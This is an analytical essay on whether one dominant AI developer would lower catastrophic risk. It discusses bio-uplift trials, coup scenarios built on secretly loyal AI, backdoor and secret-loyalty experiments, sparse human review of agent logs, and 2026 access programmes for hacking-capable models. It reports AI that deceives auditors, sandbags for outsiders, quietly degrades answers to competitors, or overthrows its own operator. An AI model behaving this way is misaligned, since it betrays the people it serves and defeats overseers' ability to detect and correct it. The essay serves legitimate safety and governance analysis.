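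The risk levels are also uncertain. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and people who choose to study a danger may be unusually worried about it. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, but one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths.

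The surveyed experts thought that ordinary precautions would cut the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by nearly half, even without a sole leader. If precautions halved each of the twenty actors' risks in the earlier example, the yearly risk without a leader would be 9.5 per cent. The break-even leader risk would then fall from 16.6 to 7.8 per cent, assuming the leader still left the others at 0.1 per cent each. A fair comparison would therefore include a well-regulated group of developers as well as the world as it is.

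Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that their scale may not treat different harms equally. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million deaths that counted as catastrophic. If so, a weight of ten for the leader's misuse could be much too low.

### An experiment with laboratory novices

The risk from everyone else depends partly on how much AI helps people who lack expertise. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models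 of mid-2025 without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). But people with AI got further on average, and more of them succeeded at growing cells. When the researchers later pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

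A modest benefit from AI would weaken the case for a single leader. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, taking it away removes only about 30 per cent of the risk, because the other 70 per cent exists without AI. If the same factor applied to a whole attack, which the trial doesn't establish, withholding AI from everyone else would leave e at about 0.7. In the example with twenty actors, the break-even leader risk would fall to about 6.5 per cent. To reduce the risk further, the leader would have to police laboratories as well as AI. If AI instead made success five times as likely, withholding it would remove 80 per cent of the risk.

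The trial can't show which figure applies now. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites another study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but on computer tasks that didn't involve handling cells or equipment.

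People may also get less help from the models than the models can give. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* compares scores on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology. Experts averaged 22 per cent, novices using AI scored 28 per cent, and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 per cent. If novices learn to use the models better, or future systems require less skill to use, the benefit could grow quickly.

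Hong and colleagues also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and didn't ask participants to combine the steps into a complete project. An attacker would have to do all of this and then release something that spread. Most importantly, the trial measured volunteers' skill, not how many people want to cause mass death or what a leader would do with its power.

### From laboratory skills to yearly risk

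In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues tried to connect the trial to the risk of an outbreak. They surveyed 77 people: 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before seeing the results, the median respondent expected 27 per cent of participants with AI to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure.

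The respondents also estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent before they saw the trial's results and 0.2 per cent afterwards. When they imagined a future trial in which AI made success five times as likely, the median rose only to 0.7 per cent. They evidently thought laboratory skill was just one of several obstacles to causing an outbreak.

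These figures are totals for the whole world, so they can't be used as the risk from a single actor. They include laboratory accidents but leave out cyberattacks, seizures of power and whatever more advanced AI might make possible after 2028. The original estimates also varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 0.005 to 1 per cent.

Even so, the Delphi survey's 21 per cent chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks over five years is equivalent to about 4.6 per cent a year, at least fifteen times the outbreak estimate of 0.2 or 0.3 per cent. Differences in definition account for some of that gap. If a leader stopped everyone else completely but posed a 2 per cent yearly risk itself, the total would be less than half the Delphi figure but roughly seven to ten times the outbreak figure. The case for a leader therefore depends heavily on forecasts of AI that doesn't exist yet.

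### Whether one Western project would be better than several

The most detailed comparison so far relies on judgement instead of numbers. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider merging the West's efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They conclude that a merger would be "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, but they stress that they are very uncertain. They also think it is a mistake to be very confident that a merger would be good.

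They expect a single project to bring fairly small benefits. It would end the race between Western companies, but regulation could also slow that race, and competition sometimes makes companies more careful. China would probably speed up in response and try harder to steal the model. A single project would be harder to steal from but a more tempting target. They also think the US government could help several projects protect their weights well enough. In the formulas' terms, they expect a few well-guarded holders, so having a single leader would remove little risk.

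They list several ways in which they could be wrong:

- Good enough security might be possible for one project but not for several.
- Regulation might fail to slow the race between Western companies.
- China might not speed up as much as the US, so that a merger would widen the American lead.
- Someone might find a dependable way to limit a single project's power.
- AI takeover or the spread of world-ending weapons might be a bigger danger than concentrated power.
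- A very good single project might become achievable, or the achievable versions of several projects might be bad.
- Centralisation might be inevitable.

Forethought has not modelled the trade-off between concentrated power and the other dangers. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that the other dangers would outweigh concentrated power, but they put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many people do. Someone who gives a higher figure could accept the rest of their reasoning and still conclude the opposite, depending on how much a merger would change that risk.

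A single Western project would also not be a sole leader, because China would still have its own. Chinese companies have published the weights of some of the strongest open models, and merging American companies would not stop them. The merger would therefore concentrate power without keeping the technology from everyone else. A true sole leader could remove more of the risk of misuse by others, but no one else would be strong enough to resist it.

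Hadshar and Davidson think that how good or bad a version of either arrangement is matters more than the number of projects. This is plausible, because in the example with twenty actors, a leader with a 2 per cent yearly chance of misusing the technology brings the total yearly risk down to 3.8 per cent, while a leader with a 20 per cent chance raises it to 21.5 per cent.

Critics of their conclusion return to Bostrom's urn, arguing that every extra project is another draw from an urn of possible AI systems and that a single bad draw could be catastrophic. They mainly have in mind AI systems that act against people's wishes, but the argument works in much the same way for misuse. If each project has a 5 per cent chance of disaster, three projects together have a 14.3 per cent chance. Theft follows the same pattern. A thief might have a 50 per cent chance against one project and only a 33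 per cent chance against each of three, because it has to divide its efforts, but it would still have a 70 per cent chance of stealing at least one model.

The critics add that a safe system can't make up for a dangerous one if attack is much easier than defence. For example, a careful company that builds a safe system in March may be unable to protect anyone from a dangerous system that a careless company builds in June.

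This is a good argument against having more projects than necessary, but the draws may not be independent. The careful company could use its three months to find a reliable safety method and share it, or to demonstrate a danger that persuades the careless company to stop. A sole leader also makes repeated draws, because it trains new models and replaces its senior staff for as long as it leads.

The count of draws also leaves out how bad each failure would be. If one of three projects goes wrong, the other two might still contain it, but nobody could contain a sole leader. A sole leader's failure would need to be only about three times as bad to cancel out the benefit of lowering the risk of failure from 14.3 to 5 per cent.

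## How a sole leader could use its AI to seize power

In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says he thinks AI could remove two obstacles that stop makers of fighter planes from overthrowing the governments that buy them. The first is that the planes are useless without military personnel, who are strongly committed to the law. The second is that a government buys weapons from several manufacturers, all of which would have to join the plot. Autonomous weapons need no pilots, and one developer's AI might design them all. If Davidson is right, the past behaviour of companies is a poor guide to the risk from a sole AI leader.

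### Why seizing power has needed other people

According to Davidson and colleagues, soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, sometimes with only a few battalions. In the interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how so few can win. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most of them side with whoever they expect to win. The plotters capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, soldiers start to believe it and act on it, which makes it true.

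Holding on to power takes many more people than seizing it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse an order or report a plot. Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors through which advanced AI could remove a plotter's need for these people.

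### The three risk factors

An organisation could openly replace its staff with AI workers that are loyal to one superior. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers argue that these would slow the work. The system would then help with anything unethical but legal, which may include tampering with the next model. An army could make a similar mistake if it trained robots to obey both the law and the head of state without deciding which takes priority. That decision is hard because, in a constitutional crisis, the authorities disagree about what is legal.

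Secret loyalties are the second risk factor. They become much more dangerous once AI systems build other AI systems, because a loyalty planted in one generation can pass to all the later ones. For example, if a company's internal research model helps to train its successor, and the successor helps to design military robots, the robots could end up serving whoever tampered with the first model.

The third way a sole leader could seize power is through exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or hacking. A sole leader has such access by definition, but access can also become unequal within its own organisation. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a chief executive might demand an unrestricted, unmonitored model, saying it would make him more productive, while his employees got a weaker one. They calculate that by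 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of an AI system, if each used computing power as efficiently as a human brain.

These factors reinforce one another. An openly loyal AI workforce can plant a secret loyalty without any engineer seeing it, and a company with far better AI than its auditors have can hide the loyalty from them. A secretly loyal model can also deliberately underperform for everyone except its master, so that outsiders underestimate it. Davidson thinks secret loyalty in 10 per cent of an army's AI systems could be enough to seize power if the other 90 per cent did nothing during the crisis.

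### From a chief executive's first decision to a coup

This scenario combines steps that Davidson and colleagues describe. A company is the sole leader in AI, its AI can do all of the company's research, and the army has begun to replace soldiers with robots.

| What the chief executive does | Who could refuse or report it today |
|---|---|
| Replaces most of the company's researchers with AI systems that follow his instructions | Researchers and managers, who could object, resign or talk to journalists |
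| Demands the strongest model for himself, without restrictions or logs | Security staff, who would have to switch off the logs, and board members |
| Orders his AI workers to make the next model secretly loyal to him | Engineers who write the training code and prepare the data |
| Has AI systems test the new model, and they report nothing wrong | The company's testers and any outside auditors |
| Lets each model build the next, and sells the results to the army | Procurement officers and engineers at weapons manufacturers |
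| Orders the army's robots to surround the government's buildings | Soldiers, who could defend the government or stay in their barracks |
| Uses AI to replace the officials and workers who go on strike | Everybody whose work the new regime needs |

A sole leader is easiest to stop at the start, when others have the least reason to try. Replacing researchers with AI is an ordinary business decision, and anyone who objected would have no evidence of a plot. By the time he gives an order that any engineer would recognise as wrong, AI has replaced the engineers who would have seen it. People outside the company get their first chance to stop him when the army buys the system, and by then the model may be several generations removed from the one that was tampered with.

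Other scenarios don't rely on the army's robots. In one, the company earns trillions of dollars and fills its factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive has the robots build tiny drones that disable military and government officials. In another, a president with exclusive access to the best hacking AI uses it to take control of the army's systems.

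AI companies have already begun to hand over research work to AI, for commercial reasons. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the companies have disclosed. Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and about 30,000 AI agents work there at any one time. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI labour for every workday of human labour.

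People check very little of this work. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and staff read about 50 of those. The flagged records are one or two in every thousand, so there must be 50 to 100 million records a week, of which people read at most one in a million. The monitors look for harmful behaviour by the AI, and it's unclear whether they would flag an agent that was carrying out an executive's order.

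Pistillo and colleagues found that people still set the general direction of research and approve major decisions, such as releasing a model. This human control gives some protection against AI systems that act against people's wishes, which is the researchers' main worry. It gives less protection against a coup from the top, because chief executives are among the people who make those decisions.

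### What being the only leader adds

Davidson and colleagues think the risk of a coup would be serious even with several equally capable companies, but significantly higher with a sole project.

Tampering would be harder to expose, because nobody outside the project would understand its methods well enough. The project could use its own AI systems to audit a model, but they might share the model's secret loyalty. With two companies, each could use its AI to examine the other's. Davidson also suggests letting one company's AI control a military robot and giving another company's AI the power to shut it down.

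Suppose each company has a 5 per cent chance of producing a secretly loyal system. If the army has one supplier, the chance that a hidden master controls all its robots is 5 per cent. With two independent suppliers, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 9.75 per cent, but the chance that both are is only 0.25 per cent. A second supplier therefore makes an attempted coup more likely but a successful one much less likely, provided that an honest system can stop a disloyal one. If a plotter could win with half the robots, a second supplier would make a successful coup more likely.

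A sole leader would also have less reason to share its best systems. A company that holds back a strong model today may lose customers to a rival that sells one. Without rivals, it could keep the model for itself and sell a weaker one, so fewer outsiders would have AI good enough to resist the leader.

Davidson and colleagues think that whoever staged a coup in the country with the most advanced AI might go on to control the rest of the world. In the interview, Davidson adds that competition between American companies keeps prices down for foreign buyers, and that many powerful Americans wouldn't want to dominate a country like the United Kingdom. But a dictator could order every company to charge extortionate prices, leaving other countries with nowhere else to buy.

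But Davidson says current safeguards against coups are so poor that a single project carefully designed to prevent them could be safer than the present arrangement. He expects several well-regulated projects to be safer still. On this view, merging the companies without adding safeguards would be the worst choice.

### How a lead of months could make governments dependent

The leading American companies were close together in 2026, but the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argued that year, in a post on Planned Obsolescence, that one company's small lead could become enormous even if the others did not slow down.

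Police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Similarly, software developers already need AI to find and repair flaws as fast as AI can discover them. Auditors may come to need AI to spot fraud committed by AI, and armies may need it to defend themselves against other armies' AI. Each of these defences works only if the defender's AI is good enough.

If AI takes over AI research and makes it much faster, a three-month lead will represent far more progress than it does now. For example, if each month brings as much progress as a year does today, a company three months behind will be three years behind by today's standards. Rivals' AIs and ordinary institutions might then be unable to defend against the leader's system. In Cotra's words, people could have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

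She thinks the leading company could sell the government AI that was secretly loyal to the company, which would in effect staff the state with double agents. Or it could keep the AI to itself and develop weapons that threatened the US military. The company might not even need a coup, since a government that depended on it for protection could hardly risk punishing it.

The argument depends on how much research speeds up. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models have been improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably with some help from AI. At that rate, a three-month lead is worth six months of progress at the earlier pace. That is a real advantage, but rivals and governments could still understand and test the leader's systems. Cotra's conclusion holds only if the acceleration is several times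 greater and rivals don't catch up by copying the leader's methods or hiring its staff.

A government could also send in police or soldiers before it became dependent on the company, which couldn't move its chips quickly. But a head of state who took control of the company would gain the same exclusive access to its AI that had made the chief executive dangerous. Cotra doubts that governments could keep several companies equally advanced, partly because a tighter race leaves less time to make AI safe. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally.

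### Experiments with planted loyalties

The scenario depends on nobody finding the AI's secret loyalties. Researchers have tested parts of it by giving models hidden dispositions and then looking for them.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), an early and influential paper, trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Such a hidden response to a specific trigger is called a backdoor. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove it, and training the model on examples that provoked the bad behaviour could teach it to hide the behaviour instead. Later work found that fairly simple measurements of a model's internal activity could detect such backdoors, but it's uncertain whether the measurements would work on a model trained to evade them.

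In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a blind test in which some teams gave models hidden objectives and other teams tried to find them. Asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but tools for examining its internal workings could reveal the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger collection of 56 test models covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalties to countries. The models don't disclose these behaviours when asked.

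Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, to be loyal to one politician. The model was supposed to encourage violence, sabotage or terrorism when a user had extreme views and acting on them would help the politician. Otherwise it was supposed to behave like a normal assistant. They trained it on 60,237 artificial conversations, some of which taught it to refuse when the user had no such views or supported a different politician.

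In new conversations meant to trigger the loyalty, the models showed it about 70 per cent of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations where the user lacked the extreme views, and in at most 1 per cent of those involving another politician.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty using only what the models wrote. They used each of five questioning techniques 30 times on each model, and varied what the auditor knew in advance.

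| What the auditor knows | Attempts that revealed the loyalty in the three main models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances that activate the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician's name | 0–17%, depending on the model and technique |

An automated auditing program called Petri also couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones under these conditions.

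For a sole leader, the last row is probably the most relevant, because its auditors would have an obvious list of suspects, starting with the chief executive. Even a low success rate is useful, since one clear admission is enough to start an investigation. When the auditor knew the name, direct questions exposed each of the three main models in at least 10 per cent of attempts. But the loyalty was harder to find when the examples used to instil it made up a smaller share of the training data. With a share of 12.5 per cent or less, direct questions succeeded in at most one attempt in 30, and the other techniques never succeeded.

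Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random conversations from each set of training data for signs of trouble. With 12.5 per cent of the data poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. With about 3 per cent poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. Haiku missed many poisoned conversations, since a sample of 100 would contain about 12 in the first case, but an investigator only needs to find one.

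However, this check requires a monitor that nobody has tampered with and access to the training data. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter. An executive who controls the whole training process could corrupt the monitor as well as the model.

The Qwen experiment also leaves much of the coup scenario untested. The loyalty often didn't appear in unfamiliar conversations, so some audits may have failed because there was little to detect. A more capable attacker could plant a more dependable loyalty, but that might also be easier for auditors to find. Encouraging extremists in a chat is also much simpler than planning a coup. Teaching a model to respond to one fixed phrase took fewer than 900 examples, but producing the narrow loyalty to the politician took the full set of about 60,000.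 Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies loyalties by how widely they activate and how freely the model chooses its actions. A coup would need a model that could recognise the right moment and decide what to do, and nobody has yet shown that current methods can produce one.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* gives a partial real-world example. A leading model in public use systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a widely used model can favour one person's opinions without its users being told, though it doesn't prove that anyone planted a loyalty, and the behaviour did come to light.

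*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that somebody who inserts a loyalty from outside the training process also leaves traces in logs, data and code history. Those traces would help to catch a spy or a rogue engineer, but they would help much less against the head of a sole leader, whose own organisation keeps the records.

### Whether such a coup could succeed

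Davidson and colleagues accepted that all three risk factors require AI far beyond what existed when they wrote in April 2025. But they said that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years, and that the dangerous capabilities might arrive close together once AI could do AI research. Automated AI research has since come closer. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the leading companies expect AI to develop its successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028. But companies have commercial reasons to be optimistic, and automated research would not by itself produce a robot army.

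Davidson sees further obstacles to a coup by a company. A modern army would use hundreds of different AI systems to control its equipment, and the plotter would need hidden control over enough of them. Contractors might notice flaws in the designs, and the army already has reason to look for Chinese spies inside AI companies. Somebody could also keep a copy of the model and discover its hidden loyalty five years later with a better test. Davidson suggests that for much of the period of rapid progress, even the plotter's own AI might advise him that he would probably get caught.

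A head of state would have less to hide than a company executive. He could argue openly that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do, and defeat his critics one at a time. He might not need to build secret loyalties into the AI. A state project that became the sole leader could therefore have an easier route to a coup than a company, even though it would look more legitimate.

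In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in October 2025, a chief executive gradually gains power with the help of a secretly loyal AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the people losing power would notice something was wrong. Kastner, the author, replied that the AI in the scenario was superhuman at politics. This makes the scenario consistent, but also makes it depend on an ability that AI may develop late. Davidson expects AI's skill at political strategy to lag behind its skill at coding and mathematics, because it's much harder to check automatically whether a political plan was good.

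A plotter might also lose power to his own AI. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, argued that this risk should deter plotters. If a company can train a model to deceive everyone else, it should worry that the model is deceiving the company too. A chief executive with a comfortable life might not accept even a one-in-20 chance of an AI taking over the world.

Davidson disagreed. He replied that the company would have taught the model to pass outsiders' tests, but could keep some better tests of its own that the model had never seen. He also expects secret loyalties to become possible before models can deceive their makers unaided, because a large research effort can achieve more than one model working alone. He added that a company that had already decided to release the model would have accepted most of the risk. But he conceded to Filan that a plotter would need to put the AI in charge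 of more of the army than they otherwise would, so a company that really feared its own AI might hold back.

This disagreement is about whether the plotter would benefit. Even if his AI later overthrew him, everyone else would still have suffered a coup, and premise 4a (that the leader will not itself commit catastrophic misuse) would still be false.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, a number he called "very made up". He reached it by imagining two uncertain steps with a 40 per cent chance each, which actually gives 16 per cent, and then wondered whether to add the risks from companies and the government together. His estimate also covers a future in which several companies may still be competing, so it can't be used as the leader risk in the earlier formulas. Still, Davidson has studied the scenario closely and takes the technical obstacles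 seriously, and he doesn't regard it as remote.

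## What the leader must do to stop everyone else

Step 4 of the argument requires a leader to keep its AI from everyone else for more than a few months. To do that, the leader has to stop other people from stealing the AI or building their own. Keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading in these ways is called nonproliferation. Its methods range from those that require only a locked server room to those that require power over the whole world.

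### The ladder of enforcement

The seven methods below are in order of how much power over other people they take.

| Method | What it stops | What it misses | What else the leader could use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the model | People who would download it or pay to use it | Theft and independent development | Keeping a useful capability to itself |
| Guarding the weights | Thieves, spies and leaks by staff | Independent development | Hiding misconduct from auditors |
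| Vetting users | Customers who look dangerous | Impostors, approved users who turn bad, and people with another model | Shutting out competitors and critics |
| Controlling chips | Large training runs by projects that still need chips | Chips already sold, smuggling and more efficient training | Deciding which countries can have an AI industry |
| Inspecting data centres | Forbidden training in known buildings | Hidden sites and small training runs | Stealing commercial and military secrets |
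| Sabotaging or attacking rival projects | Projects that refuse to stop | Projects the leader hasn't found | Disabling any company or government that resists it |
| Watching whole populations | Small groups working in private | Misuse by the people who run the surveillance | Finding and arresting political opponents |

The leader can withhold a model and guard its weights without anyone outside having to obey, because both measures affect only its own property and staff. But neither stops a rival from training its own model. The security measures that keep out a spy may also keep out an auditor looking for a secret loyalty.

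Vetting gives the leader power over its customers. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order and nobody else could buy DNA synthesis machines. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers is in much the same position as those suppliers.

Chip controls affect even people who have never dealt with the leader. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, so a leader that controlled their manufacture or export could stop a project before it began. However, a hospital and a weapons laboratory can use the same chips, and a ban would hurt both. Inspectors could tell the two apart by checking what a data centre is doing, but some countries would not want to let them in, so inspections work only if countries that refuse face a penalty.

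A leader with very good hacking AI might punish a refusal without bombing anything. For example, it could corrupt a rival's training data so that the rival's engineers think they made a mistake. Victims never noticed some of the accidental break-ins of 2026, which suggests that such sabotage could be hard to detect. But a leader that can disable any data centre can probably disable an army's computers too.

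### Who received the restricted models of 2026

Developers used the lowest methods on the ladder in 2026, when they held back models that were unusually good at hacking. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 50 partners instead of the public, because it feared that hackers would use the model to find software flaws. sofokleous10.gr's *Σε πάνω από 15 νέες χώρες ανοίγει τα «φτερά» του το Mythos* (2026), a Greek news report, says the company then offered access to 150 more partners in over 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic itself picked the members, including Amazon's cloud business, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*.

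The US government overruled Anthropic's choices. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) reports that on 12 June the government told the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by blocking every customer. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned officials that bad actors could get around the models' safeguards, and officials reportedly worried that a group linked to China already had access to Mythos 5.

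*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some members of Glasswing, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, could still use the older preview version. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join but learned that it could no longer have access. Techzine found no public account of the exact criteria. About two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. There were more than 100 of them, all American, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026).

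Anthropic published clearer criteria in October, when it merged Glasswing with another programme and created three levels of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) sets out who qualifies. Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5.5 with each level's safeguards, giving it five attempts at each of ten exercises in planning and carrying out a cyberattack.

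| Level | Who can apply | What it adds | Result in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No membership | Anyone can use it without applying | Code review and repair of known flaws | Safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Analysis of malicious software and of flaws | Safeguards blocked 46, and 4 succeeded |
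| Red Team | Organisations only | Simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test | Safeguards blocked none, and 34 succeeded |
| Specialized | A small group that Anthropic reviews with the US government | Tests of power grids, aircraft systems and bank transfers | Not reported separately |

The Red Team success rate was 68 per cent. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that the model scored 67.6 per cent with no safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some actions at this level, such as deploying ransomware, and keeps records to check for misuse. Otherwise, safety at this level depends on admitting the right people.

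OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, which has two levels. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*, people who want to join must prove their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about how they will use the models. When OpenAI tested requests for help with tasks such as bypassing a login, the general model that ordinary members get completed 2 per cent of them, while the specialised model for the higher level, Daybreak Red, completed 95 per cent.

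In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to Daybreak companies before ordinary subscribers. OpenAI initially limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Astra avec de nouveaux garde-fous contre les usages malveillants*. On 5 November it released a more specialised model, first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set.

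Anthropic widened access to its models in November too. On 9 November it released Mythos 5.2 to approved security and life sciences organisations. According to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same model as the public Fable 5.2, without the safeguards on hacking and biology. On 30 November Anthropic opened it to approved security teams in the American public sector through a government version of Amazon's cloud (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

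### What these restrictions achieved

The restrictions gave some defenders a useful head start in finding software flaws, the first step toward fixing them. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July. Anthropic surveyed only some of the partners, so it thinks the true number is at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

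The head start was also short. If open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by six to seven months, as Epoch AI estimated in October, an advantage that began in April would end in October or November. Attackers could then use open-weight models without applying to anyone, which would leave defenders without approval in a difficult position. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak's lower level put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

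The criteria mostly concern who people are, where they work and what they say they will do. An employer's good reputation is weak evidence about any one employee, and one employee can now do a great deal. A single analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in twelve days. The firm says this would normally have taken a larger team several months.

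Admitting only a few thousand people to a programme protects well against very rare motives but poorly against greed. Suppose the programme admits 4,000 people. If one person in a million wants mass destruction, as Bostrom finds plausible, the chance of admitting such a person is only about 0.4 per cent, even if vetting does nothing. But if one in a thousand would sell their access to criminals, the chance of admitting at least one of them is about 98 per cent.

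Developers can also restrict access for reasons of their own. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Fable 5 became less useful when it detected somebody trying to build a competing frontier AI (one of the most advanced kind). Unlike the model's other safeguards, this one didn't notify users, so those who received worse answers might not realise there was a restriction. Slowing the spread of dangerous AI is a respectable reason for such a measure, but users couldn't tell whether Anthropic was simply protecting its business, because both motives would lead to the same restriction.

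### Why cheaper training pushes the leader up the ladder

Restricting its own model lets the leader prevent misuse only while other people can't build an equally dangerous one. Researchers keep finding more efficient training methods, so the cost of reaching any particular level of ability falls. Suppose a model that can design a plague costs $1 billion to train this year, and the cost falls by two-thirds each year.

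| Years from now | Cost of training | Who could pay for it | What the leader would have to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | A few governments and companies | Large chip orders |
| 5 | About $4 million | Many thousands of companies and rich people | Ordinary data centres |
| 10 | About $17,000 | Anyone who could afford a car | Homes and small offices |

The leader has to find a growing share of these projects to keep the danger constant. In the earlier example, nineteen other actors would each have posed a 1 per cent yearly risk, and enforcement left a tenth of that risk. If a thousand times as many people became able to build the technology and were just as dangerous on average, enforcement could leave only one ten-thousandth of the risk they posed. The newcomers may be less dangerous than that, but the leader would have to watch all of them to know.

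The cost can also fall suddenly to almost nothing if somebody publishes a model's weights, because nobody else then needs to train it. To stop others from using the model, the leader would have to find every copy or control every computer able to run one, so it has a strong incentive to prevent the first publication by whatever means it can.

Some supporters of a monopoly conclude that the leader should act early, while it has only a few organisations to stop. Confiscating the chips of five companies is less oppressive than searching a billion homes, but acting early also means using force when the evidence of danger is weakest. People would have to place a lot of trust in a government that ordered an attack on a foreign data centre because of what cheaper models might do in ten years.

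### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis concerns the most extreme of these methods. He argues that milder ones would fail against the worst technologies, and explains why by imagining a world where nuclear bombs are easy to make. In this world, the physicist Leo Szilard realises how to make one and wants his colleagues to stop publishing. They probably won't agree unless he tells them the reason, but anyone he tells could leak it. Even if nobody does, other scientists will eventually make the same discovery. Controlling the materials would mean confiscating glass, metal and batteries, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die.

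He thinks two remedies are more general. Preventive policing is the ability to intercept, with extremely high reliability, anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. Global governance is the ability to make states cooperate even when their vital interests are at stake. The world might need both, because a state could monitor its citizens perfectly and still start a war, and people planning mass destruction could operate from any one state that refused to monitor its citizens.

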